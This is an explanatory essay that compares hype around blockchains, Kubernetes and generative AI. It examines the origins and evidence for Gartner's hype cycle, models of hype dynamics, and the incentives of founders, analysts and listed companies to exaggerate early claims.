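# Hype cycles in technology adoption: blockchains, Kubernetes and generative AI compared

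## What is the hype cycle, and why are these three technologies compared?

The hype cycle is a curve that the research and advisory firm Gartner has used since 1995 to describe how expectations of a new technology change over time. The curve rises steeply to a peak, drops into a trough, then climbs again more slowly and levels off once the technology has become ordinary. Hype here means attention and promises that exceed the evidence at the time. A technology can be hyped whether or not it proves useful. Promoters of the railways and of the internet promised too much too early, and investors lost fortunes, but both technologies came into general use.

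Blockchains, the software system Kubernetes and generative AI have each gone through a period of large promises since the early 2010s. Liam Proven's "Containers, cloud, blockchain, AI – it's all the same old BS", published on the technology news site The Register in February 2026, reported the view of an unnamed engineer at the software company Red Hat that these were successive waves of the same nonsense. Ludditus' *A Big Beautiful Bullshit List*, a blog post supporting the article, gives the engineer's full list: containers, Kubernetes, the cloud, anything sold "as a service", blockchain and, as arguably the worst of them, generative AI. DT Next's *Artificial deja vu* also compares blockchain with AI. It recalls that in 2017 companies added "blockchain" to their names and watched their share prices jump, whether or not they used the technology, and finds the same mood in chief executives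 who now declare their companies "AI-first".

### What the three technologies are

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that agree on each addition, so no single party controls it. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, runs on the best-known blockchain, which anyone can join. Groups of companies have also built enterprise blockchains, which only approved members can join.

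A container packages a program with what it needs to run, so that the program behaves the same on a programmer's laptop as on a rented server. An engineer can manage a few containers by hand, but a large company may run thousands. Kubernetes, open-source software that Google first released in 2014, automates that work by placing containers across many machines, restarting the ones that crash and adding copies when demand rises.

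Generative AI refers to AI models that produce text, code, images or actions. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. An AI agent is a generative AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

These technologies are very different, though they partly overlap. Anyone with a phone can use generative AI, while Kubernetes is infrastructure software that few people outside computing departments have heard of. *AI agent infrastructure* (Bram, 2026) describes how Red Hat, the engineer's employer, is selling Kubernetes as the base on which companies can run AI agents. Some of the demand for Kubernetes now depends on the demand for AI.

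In an online discussion of the article, one reader said the engineer had confused marketing names with useful services. By the engineer's logic, the reader wrote, grandparents who want to back up their phone photos ought to run a storage server at home. Others wanted to judge the technologies on the list separately. One defended containers as handy for running software reliably, and in the same comment called blockchain the best tool yet for scamming people. Readers also argued about the cost of the cloud, which means renting computers from a company such as Amazon. Some said it is much cheaper to buy a machine that runs steadily all year, while others replied that most companies are too small to pay for staff to look after it day and night. Both can be right, since the answer depends on who is renting and for what.

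These are the opinions of anonymous readers, not evidence about the technologies. But the reply does point to the weakness in the complaint. The engineer may well be right that the sales talk is the same each time, but the technologies being sold could still differ.

### Where the curve came from

*The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992), a trade-magazine article by a consultant and industry analyst, described publicity running ahead of usefulness before Gartner had a chart of it. In its graph, one line showed how useful a technology was to a company's computing department, and the other showed its publicity, which included the number of trade-press articles and conferences, talk among industry analysts, and advertising buzzwords. Publicity peaked well before the technology was ready and faded once it was.

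Both of Fosdick's examples attracted early publicity, but only one came to dominate its market. IBM announced its database DB2 in 1983, and most of the attention came between then and 1985. DB2 became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990. The other example was expert systems, an early form of AI that applied rules written down from human specialists. Articles in Fortune in the mid-1980s predicted that expert systems would alter commercial computing by 1990, and analysts predicted that traditional programmers would be obsolete within a decade. Expert systems became a useful niche tool but did not make programmers obsolete. Fosdick wrote that the article could not verify the graph with numbers, and that the usefulness line described only technologies that succeed.

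Jackie Fenn, then new at Gartner, published the firm's version in 1995. According to the blockchain critic David Gerard, Fenn adapted both Fosdick's graph and the phrase "hype phase" for a report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fosdick likewise says that Gartner took up the idea, often without giving credit. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) does credit him, noting in a parenthesis that "Howard Fosdick and others" had observed hype coming before maturity. Fenn has named other influences, which are compatible with these accounts. They include economists' theories of long waves of boom and slump, and John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress*, which suggested the names of the stages. An important difference between the two charts is that Gartner's has a single line, which recovers.

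### The five phases

The names below are Gartner's current ones, and most of the detail comes from Linden and Fenn.

1. The innovation trigger is a breakthrough, a public demonstration or a product launch that gets people talking. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations the press is explaining how much will change, and start-ups crowd in. The first products are expensive and awkward. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although its chip was likely to end up costing about $5. Most companies look on without buying.
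3. In the trough of disillusionment some of the early trials fail in public, journalists lose interest, and weaker suppliers merge or close. The survivors go on improving their products. Even at the end of this phase, often well under 5 percent of the potential market has adopted the technology.
4. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear and users work out what the technology is good for. Adoption climbs towards 30 percent.
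5. On the plateau of productivity mainstream adoption takes off and the benefits are accepted. The plateau may be high or low, depending on whether the technology suits nearly everybody or only a niche.

Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years as the normal time to complete the cycle, two to four for fast technologies, and one or two decades for slow ones. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) puts it at three to five years in many cases and adds that some innovations "fall off along the way". The 2003 report also described exceptions. "Ghost" technologies work but find too few buyers, others go extinct when a competitor overtakes them, and "phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, alternate repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. These exceptions allow almost any history to be made to fit the scheme afterwards, so it is more useful to test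 the narrower claim that most technologies follow the standard cycle.

### What the line measures

In 2003 Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and the horizontal one "maturity". ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009) reported an announcement by the Gartner analyst Mark Raskino that the vertical axis would now read "expectations". Gartner made the change because press coverage of a technology's failures can keep it highly visible even in the trough, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, which appears to reproduce Gartner's own text. The horizontal axis is now time, and Gartner describes it as relating expectations to the innovation's proven value as the years pass.

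The new label removed one oddity but left a larger one, because the curve tracks talk about a technology at first and its use later. Linden and Fenn wrote that "vacuous hype", mainly from the media, drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. Fosdick had plotted talk and use on separate lines, and CIO Wiki notes that Gartner offers no formula for combining them.

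Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement, arguing until they agree. They give more weight to the level of hype in the early phases and to maturity and adoption in the later ones. The same technology can be in two places at once. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. A technology can also stay in nearly the same place for years. When Fenn showed an audience the original 1995 chart in 2009, Column 2's *Gartner’s 2009 Hype Cycle* (2009) remarked that speech recognition had hardly moved in ten years. A published hype cycle usually shows many technologies on a single date, each as a dot on a line that Gartner had already drawn. The line therefore doesn't record measurements the way a chart of share prices does.

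### From a warning to advice on timing

Fenn has described the first version of the chart as "an adopter beware type of message". Companies were buying new technology before anyone had learned how to use it, and the chart was a warning that the excitement would pass. In 1999 a colleague used the curve to predict a slump in internet commerce, and the dot-com crash that followed established the chart's reputation. By 2003 Linden and Fenn were advising companies against both investing in a technology merely because it was fashionable and ignoring one merely because it had gone out of fashion.

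The second half of that lesson has since grown. Gartner, which sells this guidance to subscribers, sorts companies into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters (Types A, B and C). It tells clients willing to take risks that moving early may bring rewards, and suggests that others wait until someone else has shown tangible value. The trough has become a possible time to buy. CIO Wiki goes further and promises that a company able to foresee the turning points can find the best deals and talent before others do. Fenn has also warned that the serious threats to a company's survival probably come from moving too late.

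To warn buyers, Gartner needed only the left half of the curve, where enthusiasm outruns the product. Advice on timing also relies on the right half, and on the much stronger claim that the recovery will come and a buyer can tell roughly when. Others have borrowed that claim for their own ends. Gerard describes how promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain answered each setback by pointing at the curve, as though a slump proved that a recovery would follow. Gerard objects that nobody at the bottom of the trough yet has the evidence to tell a technology that will recover from one that won't.

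If the Red Hat engineer's complaint is taken as a verdict on the tools, I think the engineer and the promoters both make the mistake of judging a technology by its publicity. The promoters infer success from a slump in publicity, while the engineer would be inferring worthlessness from too much of it.

### Four measures

A better way to judge the three technologies is to ask the same four things of each.

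The first point of comparison is use, meaning how many people or companies run the technology, how often, and for real work rather than a trial. How much people talk about a technology is a poor guide to its use. Kelsey Hightower, one of the best-known advocates of Kubernetes, recalled in The Stack's *Kelsey Hightower says cloud needs to scale down* that at the height of the excitement it felt as though everyone was running containers, when the true share was probably under 1 percent. His figure is a guess from memory, but he had little reason to understate it.

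Value to the user is what people gain from the technology compared with what they would otherwise have used, after subtracting its price, the time spent learning it and the work of fixing the problems it causes. It is the hardest of the four to measure, and the hype cycle is imprecise about it. Gartner's plateau is supposed to be the stage where benefits are accepted, but the figure Linden and Fenn give for it, about 30 percent of the target audience, measures adoption.

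The third measure compares the money invested with the money earned. It concerns suppliers and their investors, whose results can differ from those of users. For example, a free, open-source program may save its users a great deal without earning its developers anything.

The last is the record of dated forecasts against outcomes. An inflated expectation, in the strict sense, is a dated claim or forecast that the outcome fell short of when it came due. "Blockchain will transform every industry" has no date, so it can never be shown wrong. The operating system UNIX shows why forecasts should be tracked separately, since a forecast can fail even when the technology is good. Writing in 1992, Fosdick recalls analysts and vendors announcing in the early 1980s that UNIX would take over business computing by the end of the decade. By then it had become well suited to business, but in 1992 it still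 had not gained the market share he was waiting for.

A hypothetical example shows how the four can give very different results. Suppose a firm spends $50 million developing a program that arranges meetings, and forecasts 8,000 corporate customers within three years. It gets 10,000, whose staff open the program every day, and it collects $80 million in fees from these customers against $10 million in running costs. The program saves each employee 20 minutes of emailing a day, but they spend the same 20 minutes correcting its mistakes. It therefore succeeds on use, money and the forecast, but saves its users no time overall.

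Blockchains and Kubernetes are old enough that many early forecasts about them can now be checked, but many forecasts about generative AI cannot be checked yet, and that technology is still changing from month to month. The two older cases might supply a base rate (how often something has happened in similar cases) as a starting estimate for generative AI. Two cases are very few for a base rate, though, and Gartner's curve offers a much larger class to draw on, provided that technologies really do follow it.

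## How often do technologies follow the curve?

Perhaps one technology in five goes through the whole cycle, from first excitement through disappointment to widespread use, according to The Economist's August 2024 article "Artificial intelligence is losing hype". The Economist also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment do not rise again. Both estimates are rough and are based on lists that Gartner compiled for its clients rather than for research. Even so, they fit badly with Gartner's chart, on which the line always recovers.

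### Two curves in one

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced the chart to two older theories. In the theory of expectations, excitement about something new swells and then collapses, forming a bell-shaped curve. In the theory of the technology S-curve, performance improves slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, reproduce the drawing that merges the two curves into Gartner's single line.

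The formulas below aren't Gartner's, but they give the right shape. The pulse of attention can be a normal curve:

h(t) = A · exp(−(t − p)² / (2w²))

Here A is the height of the peak, p is the year in which it comes, and w sets how long the excitement lasts. Maturity can be a logistic curve:

m(t) = M / (1 + exp(−k(t − c)))

M is the level at which the technology settles, c is the year it reaches half that level, and k sets how steep the climb is. Expectations are the sum E(t) = h(t) + m(t).

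Suppose attention peaks at 80 points in year 2 (w = 1), and maturity levels off at 50 points, reaching half of that in year 6 (k = 1).

| Year | Attention alone | Maturity | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 49 | 49 |

With both curves, expectations fall from 81 to 14 and then climb back to 49, as in Gartner's picture. Without the S-curve, only the attention column is left, and it drops to zero and stays there. The whole recovery comes from the assumption that the technology will mature, so citing the curve as proof that a struggling technology will recover is circular.

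The peak gives almost no indication of whether a technology will mature. In year 2, the technology that will mature scores 81 and the one that never will scores 80. The depth of the trough depends on how soon maturity arrives. If the halfway point moves from year 6 to year 3 and nothing else changes, the lowest point after the peak rises from about 13 to about 44, which most people would hardly call a trough.

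Adding the curves is itself questionable, because there is no obvious way to decide how many newspaper articles equal a given improvement in a battery. Using points in the table obscures this problem. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen find that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact, which leaves companies with little guidance on when to start, expand or stop investing.

Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the full pattern, including the second rise in expectations. If so, renewed enthusiasm is weak evidence that a product has improved, and it would be safer to evaluate the product directly.

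### Counting what happened

In late 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's old charts after a quick search turned up no useful review by anyone else. His review, which Machine Learning Times republished as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), covered the annual chart for emerging technologies. It compared the technologies Gartner had picked, and the positions it had given them, with what became of them. Icon Ventures said the predictions had held up "not that well."

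Mullany found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable hype cycle, and that Gartner had missed the early stages of most of the important technologies adopted after 2000. According to counts in CIO Wiki, out of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing, 3D printing and natural-language search, appeared early and then roughly followed the curve. Around 65 of some 250 appeared on the chart only once, among them "truth verification" in 2004 and "social TV" in 2011.

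The Economist later extended Mullany's work and arrived at its figure of about a fifth. This is much higher than Mullany's handful out of 200, probably because the two counts used different criteria. Mullany counted a technology only if it went through the cycle and Gartner spotted it early and charted it correctly. The Economist looked at what happened to the technologies themselves. It found that many came into wide use without a boom and bust, while others went through both but did not recover.

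Its two estimates also imply that about 50 in every 100 technologies enter the trough. This is because the 20 that pass through the trough and recover are the four in ten that get out. Another 30 stay in the trough, and the remaining 50 never enter it. This calculation assumes that "rising again" means reaching widespread use. It also depends on the estimate of "perhaps a fifth". If the true share were 15 or 25 in 100, the number entering the trough would be about 38 or 63.

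Linden and Fenn told Gartner's clients in 2003 that most technologies would "inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment". By The Economist's figures, about half do. About 40 percent of technologies already in the trough recover, so a promoter who responds to bad news by predicting a recovery will more often be wrong than right. But recovery is still common enough that critics can't treat a slump as proof of failure.

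Academic researchers have also questioned the curve. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles, a test likely to favor the model, and found "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every case will include all three.

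### Problems with Gartner's list

These counts rely on Gartner's charts, which nobody designed as a data set. Gartner's analysts choose technologies that they think matter to their clients, and each chart has limited room. The firm still tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone", whose importance it was slow to see. Technologies that people are already talking about are also more likely to get onto a chart, so the list probably includes too few quiet successes and too few ideas that failed before anyone noticed them. Among technologies in general, the share that goes through the full cycle may well be lower than a fifth.

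A technology's disappearance from a chart is hard to interpret. According to one analyst, technologies can now stay on the chart he worked on for at most three years, to make room for new ones, so an entry can disappear because it failed, succeeded or reached the time limit. WiMAX, a wireless standard that competed to become the basis of fourth-generation mobile networks, was at the peak in 2005, in the trough in 2006 and then gone. It lost to its rival, LTE, so counting it as a failure is fair. Mesh networking, in which devices pass on one another's signals, is harder to classify. It entered in 2003, appeared on nine of the next eleven annual charts, never got past the trough and then disappeared. Someone working from the charts alone would record it as a failure, but home Wi-Fi systems that use the idea have since become ordinary products.

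Technologies also change names. CIO Wiki traces the analysis of large collections of data from "data mining" in the 1990s to "analytics" in the 2000s and "big data" around 2010. A researcher who treats each name as a separate technology will count three, two of which faded, even though the same idea has been growing for decades.

The movement of the dots is not independent evidence either. "We never go backwards," one Gartner analyst has said of how the firm updates its charts. If analysts have moved a technology forward too soon, they leave it in place until the market catches up, since moving it back would mean admitting a mistake. They sometimes break this rule. Edge AI, which runs on local devices rather than in a data centre, moved forward on the AI chart in 2023 and back in 2024, and Gartner (2026) again mentions "repositioned" technologies on this October's AI chart. But as long as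 most dots can only move to the right, the charts will show technologies advancing almost regardless of what happens to them.

Two careful people could also easily disagree about which technologies followed the curve, because they have to decide what counts as success. 3D printing is on CIO Wiki's short list of technologies that did. Companies use it, and the wiki puts the market at $10 billion, but the printers never caught on with ordinary consumers, so whether 3D printing recovered depends on whose expectations are the standard. The same page describes podcasts as still waiting for mass adoption fifteen years after their peak in 2005, even though tens of millions of people were already listening to them.

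Another problem is that a slow technology may need a decade or two to finish the cycle. A technology that fell into the trough in 2021 had had only three years to climb out when The Economist published its estimate, and some that looked stuck may have recovered since or may still recover. Speech recognition matured decades after the first chart showed it as nearly mature.

Counting a dropped or recent entry as a failure makes recovery look rarer than it is, while a generous definition of success makes it look more common. The 40 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low, and so could any estimate for generative AI based on it.

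### Evidence from outside the charts

A better test would measure attention independently of Gartner. Steinert and Leifer tried this on a small scale. They chose three of the 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009: tidal power, solar panels, and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest. After comparing the results with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged the firm to adopt a mathematical model so that its placements could rest on measurements. Their method is sounder than counting dots, but three technologies from one industry are far too few to show how often technologies follow the curve.

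The shape of the curve is as unreliable as its frequency. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors needed. It describes a hype by how high enthusiasm rises, how far it falls and how long the episode lasts. It reports that these patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For example, a failed trial of one gene therapy may do limited damage if doctors and investors still believe in gene therapy as a whole.

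How often technologies follow the curve also depends on what counts as a single technology. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen took sixteen published illustrations of the history of AI and rescaled each to range from −10 to +10. Taken together, the illustrations show 1995 to 2010 as a cold period. Yet between 2000 and 2010, research boomed on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on the web so that software could reason about it. None of the sixteen illustrations mentions this boom, though it would be obvious in a history of the Semantic Web.

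Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have been through more than one hype cycle. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information business that ignored them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana admitted in a co-written article that expectations had been too high. Agents attracted attention again with the rise of web services, and they are now central again to the excitement about AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that the history of AI consists of many overlapping hype cycles. Their example also suggests that recoveries are hard to count, because a second rise in expectations may be the start of a plateau or just another peak.

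Web traffic is a newer source of evidence. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes research that found visits to generative AI sites dipped during 2023, then rose again as companies released better models. The researchers suspect that visits dipped because universities in the United States, China and Europe were on holiday. A seasonal dip can easily be mistaken for the trough in Gartner's curve. Visits also measure use, whereas the curve is supposed to show expectations. People can use a product more while growing less impressed with it, so rising traffic doesn't rule out a trough.

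### Why disappointment can be sudden

The two-curve formula describes a fall in attention but doesn't explain it. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) offers a possible explanation based on a queue. Pieces of information about a new technology arrive in a public pool at an average rate λ, all of them enthusiastic at first. Experts read them at a higher rate μ, always choosing the piece that has waited longest. If that piece has waited longer than a threshold T, the drawbacks have had time to come to light, so it has turned sceptical and the expert discards it. Otherwise it is still enthusiastic and goes back into the pool with its waiting time reset to zero. The number of pieces in the pool represents the public's expectations.

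At first the pool is nearly empty and waits are short, so every piece goes back in and the pool grows at the rate λ. As the pool fills, waits get longer, until newly added pieces wait longer than T. This has no visible effect at first, because the pieces that will turn sceptical are at the back of the queue. When the experts reach those pieces, they discard them one after another, and the pool drains at the rate μ − λ.

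If λ is 2 pieces a day, μ is 10 a day and T is 30 days, the pool grows for 180 days to 360 pieces, then shrinks to 60 in less than 38 days. The drop of 300 pieces is μ times T, the model's formula for the height of a hype, so the crash is bigger when flaws take longer to discover. Hashemi and colleagues compare the process to a Pythagorean cup, which has a hidden siphon that empties it once it is filled past a certain level.

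The model makes the suddenness plausible because it needs only a delay between the appearance of doubts and their effect, without anyone panicking or copying anyone else. But it assumes the disappointment. Information can turn from enthusiastic to sceptical but never the other way, so the technology can never turn out better than people expected. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately leave out technical maturity and model only the social half of Gartner's curve, so the model has no plateau. If the model kept running, the pool would fill and empty repeatedly, but they study only one cycle. They show that three numbers are enough to produce a hype of any height and length, but they don't test the model against the history of a real technology.

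*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, brings technical progress back into the explanation of hype. In its model, better performance raises expectations, the media amplify them, and adoption funds further improvement. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot, much as Gartner describes. The paper still describes the real-world evidence for the hype cycle as "mixed". The simulations can't settle how often the pattern occurs, because they show only that the model can produce it.

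### The chart as a tool for timing

Gartner can reply that it never presented the curve as a law. Fenn has called the chart "a mirror held up to reality" and denies that it is a prophecy. On its website, Gartner presents it as a guide to avoiding four mistakes: adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late and hanging on to it too long. Such a guide can be useful even if many technologies depart from the curve.

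The hype cycle's practical use is fairly modest. When software as a service (programs that customers rent over the internet) was heading into the trough, one Gartner analyst told cautious clients that it wasn't for them yet, and bolder ones that they could go ahead if they knew what to watch out for. The chart can also help a company's technology planners explain to their managers why they are ignoring a technology that is in all the newspapers, or asking for money for one the press has written off. For the quiet years, CIO Wiki sensibly advises companies to decide in advance what price or level of performance would make the technology worth buying, and to check from time to time whether it has reached that level.

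Fenn's guidance for the trough is that a company should carry on with a technology that is valuable to it, whatever other people are saying. This is good advice, but it hardly depends on the curve, because a company could follow it without knowing whether the technology was in a trough.

The curve matters when a buyer uses it to predict what will happen next, and Gartner's people have not always discouraged that. According to the 2009 notice *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn and Raskino's book *Mastering the Hype Cycle* claimed to offer managers "a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation". Some clients relied on the chart's forecasts. One analyst recalled a complaint from a client who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to move at a certain speed. The technology languished, and the client could not use it.

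Recognising the turning points as they happen is difficult even in theory. In the second half of their paper, Hashemi and colleagues calculate how quickly an observer could detect from a noisy signal that the peak has passed. Earlier detection comes with more false alarms. Their calculation also assumes that a fall is coming and that only its date is unknown. A real buyer doesn't know that a fall is coming, and in the trough has the harder job of guessing whether there will be a recovery.

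Such a buyer can at least use the base rate to calculate the return it needs. Suppose a company spends $1 million on each of ten technologies in the trough and gets nothing back from those that never recover. If all ten recovered, the company would break even with an average return of $1 million each. If only four recover, those four have to return an average of $2.5 million each.

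## Who gains when early claims are exaggerated?

A company that buys a technology in the trough loses money if the recovery never comes. By then, many of the people who talked the technology up have already gained, because their rewards depended on what others expected of it. Founders can raise money, investors can resell their stakes at a higher price, and managers can earn a reputation for being up to date before anyone knows whether the technology works. The best evidence concerns share prices, because researchers can measure the effect of an announcement to the day. These gains don't require dishonesty, since a founder who believes an inflated claim profits from it as much as one who doesn't.

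### Founders and investors

A founder with an unfinished product has little to sell except its future. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), a review of research on technological promises, quotes the sociologist Harro van Lente: "By sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate." Van Lente and a colleague, Arie Rip, described how a promise turns into an obligation. It starts as a claim that something might be possible. Once funders and other companies find it plausible, they put it on their agendas, and engineers then have a target to meet. Rivals worry about being left out, and funders who have already paid have a reason to defend their decision. The project gains a "protected space" in which it can continue for a time without proving itself.

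The standard example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that computer chips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Chipmakers believed him and kept paying for the research that made it happen, so van Lente calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Pollock and Williams warn that this description can suggest that any prediction would come true if enough trusted people repeated it. For Moore's prediction to come true, it also had to be physically possible to make chips smaller.

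Founders exaggerate these promises partly because they compete for attention. Geels and Smit, quoted by Pollock and Williams, argue that forecasters are not simply ignorant, and that promoters set early promises high to attract sponsors. Exaggeration can also persist because investors expect it. Suppose they assume that every founder doubles the likely revenue, so they halve every forecast. They will then value a founder who honestly forecasts $10 million as if the likely revenue were $5 million. A founder who also expects $10 million but forecasts $20 million will get the right valuation.

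Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, have their own reasons to favour large claims. Suppose a fund is choosing between two investments of $1 million. One has a 90 percent chance of returning $2 million, for an average return of $1.8 million. The other has a 5 percent chance of returning $60 million and otherwise fails, for an average return of $3 million. A fund that can afford many such bets should prefer the second. Founders therefore learn to describe the $60 million outcome and say little about the 95 percent chance of failure.

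Investors can also profit without any product succeeding, by selling to someone more optimistic. *Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) uses the office-rental company WeWork as its worst case. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion before its failed attempt to sell shares to the public. Its founder, Adam Neumann, resigned in exchange for a package of nearly $1.7 billion, and four years later the company was worth about $361 million, less than 1 percent of its peak. WeWork is an extreme case, and heavy losses do not always mean that a company's promise was empty. Sramek and Yatani also criticise Uber for its years of losses, but Uber later reported an operating profit for 2023.

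### Analyst firms

Pollock and Williams call firms such as Gartner "promissory organisations", by which they mean intermediaries that routinely make claims about the future and so help to shape the markets they describe. These firms promote general visions of where a technology is going, but they also examine individual vendors' promises, often critically, so they can restrain hype as well as spread it.

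Gartner sells advice to both buyers and sellers of technology. Vendors accounted for "a little under one quarter" of its contract value in 2024, according to Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*. Contract value, roughly what subscribers pay in a year, was $5.3 billion, so vendors were paying somewhat less than $1.3 billion a year to a firm whose analysts rate their products. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, Gartner also helps companies choose AI tools and helps the makers of those tools decide what to build and how to price it. It tells shareholders that AI offers "a long-term growth runway" because executives will need guidance for many years.

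Gartner sells advice, so it gains when a technology seems both important and confusing. It doesn't need the technology to succeed, because a disappointed client may want advice as much as an excited one. But it has a reason not to let technology vendors buy good ratings, because most of its subscription income comes from other customers, who would have little reason to pay for ratings they thought were for sale.

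People have long argued about whether vendors can buy influence with analysts. SiliconANGLE's *Behind the research curtain* (2025) complains of "pay-to-play" services that permeate the analyst business. Lusher Advisory's *Why Analysts Need Your Briefing* (2026) calls pay-to-play a myth and argues that reputable firms keep research apart from sales because their credibility depends on it. Lusher Advisory works in analyst relations, presenting vendors to analysts, so it has an interest in the answer. Settling the question would require comparing the ratings of paying and non-paying vendors whose products were equally good.

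There is better evidence that the ratings matter. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams studied Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that places vendors according to their "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". One vendor described answering a questionnaire that ran to about 50 pages. Managers at another, which the researchers call SoftCo, complained that Gartner's analyst was vain and had marked them down unfairly. Gartner defended its ratings by saying that colleagues review every assessment and managers must approve it. Customers joked that the chart might be flawed, but they used it anyway.

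A customer who doubts an analyst firm's ratings may still have reason to use them. SoftCo was building a system for the organisation of an IT manager whom the researchers call Sergio, and the work had been floundering. Sergio befriended the Gartner analyst, then let SoftCo know that Gartner was watching the project for evidence of SoftCo's ability to execute. SoftCo sent highly competent staff, and Sergio got a better service, though he wasn't sure he agreed with Gartner's rating.

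Analysts can also decide what counts as a market. An English council, called "Melchester" in *The business of expectations*, asked Gartner about a little-known vendor, its preferred supplier of a customer-management system. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the vendor and advised against it. The vendor replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company and was impressed, but some of the council's buyers were already suspicious, and the vendor soon dropped out of the running. Vendors have learned from such experiences. The start-up Juvo, which used mobile-phone payments to judge whether people without bank accounts were good credit risks, struggled to fit into any of the analysts' markets. It hired analyst-relations specialists, who coined the label "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts endorsed the new category, and press coverage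 followed.

Analysts seem to suffer little when their forecasts fail. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions before more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. When he asked whether that had happened even by the time of the talk, few people raised their hands. He then asked how many of their campuses offered courses taught partly online, got a better response and moved on. The audience also laughed at his prediction that Western Governors University, an online university founded by a group of US states, would have a dramatic impact, though it has since become one of the largest universities in the country.

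### Listed companies

During the dot-com boom, some companies raised their share price by changing their name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. They measured the cumulative abnormal return, which adds up the daily differences between a share's actual return and the return one would expect from the market:

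CAR = Σ (actual return − expected return)

The gain over the ten days around the announcement of a name change was about 74 percent. It was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and the researchers found no sign that it wore off afterwards. They called the gain permanent, but the name changes all came before the crash of 2000, so "permanent" can only mean that the gain outlasted the announcement.

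In December 2017, Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company in New York State, announced that it would change its name to Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. Its blockchain business never began operating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, cancelled the registration of its shares in 2021. Later that year the SEC accused three men of insider trading before the announcement. According to the SEC, one of them sold his shares within two hours of the news and made more than $160,000.

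*Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), in which Stephanie Cheng and three co-authors summarise their own research, shows that the drinks company was one of many. They searched the forms on which US companies report important events and found 224 companies that had mentioned blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency. For the 82 with enough data, they read the first such report and classed the company as "speculative" if it had no real commitment to blockchain or track record in it, and as "existing" if it did. From January 2017 onwards, speculative companies made up 77 percent of those reporting. Their shares jumped on the news and lost most of the gain within 30 days. The shares of existing companies barely moved, possibly because investors already knew about their blockchain work.

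Two larger or broader samples show similar results. *I Am a Blockchain Too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and reports an average abnormal return of about 5 percent on the day, with higher returns for speculative announcements and smaller companies. *Blockchain speculation or value creation* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2021) found an average initial rise of about 13 percent on news of a company's first blockchain investment, followed by reversals over the next three months.

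Suppose a company's market value rises by 13 percent from $100 million, then falls all the way back a few weeks later. Shareholders who keep their shares gain $13 million on paper and then lose it. Those who sell before the fall make a profit, which comes from whoever bought their shares. The company can also gain if it issues new shares while the price is high.

### Managers and engineers

The person who chooses a technology for a company is often spending someone else's money. In *Chasing the Hottest IT*, Ping Wang (2010) studied 109 large companies over a decade, using press coverage and their annual IT budgets. Companies that the press linked with fashionable technologies did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term.

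Companies that spent money on the fashionable technology also had better reputations and higher executive pay, but their performance was worse at first and better in the long run, which fits the idea that a new system takes time to learn. So the technologies had some value for the companies that bought them, but executives were rewarded years before shareholders were, even when a company was linked to the technology only in the press. Wang's data can't fully rule out the reverse explanation, that well-regarded companies with well-paid executives attract more press coverage of whatever they do.

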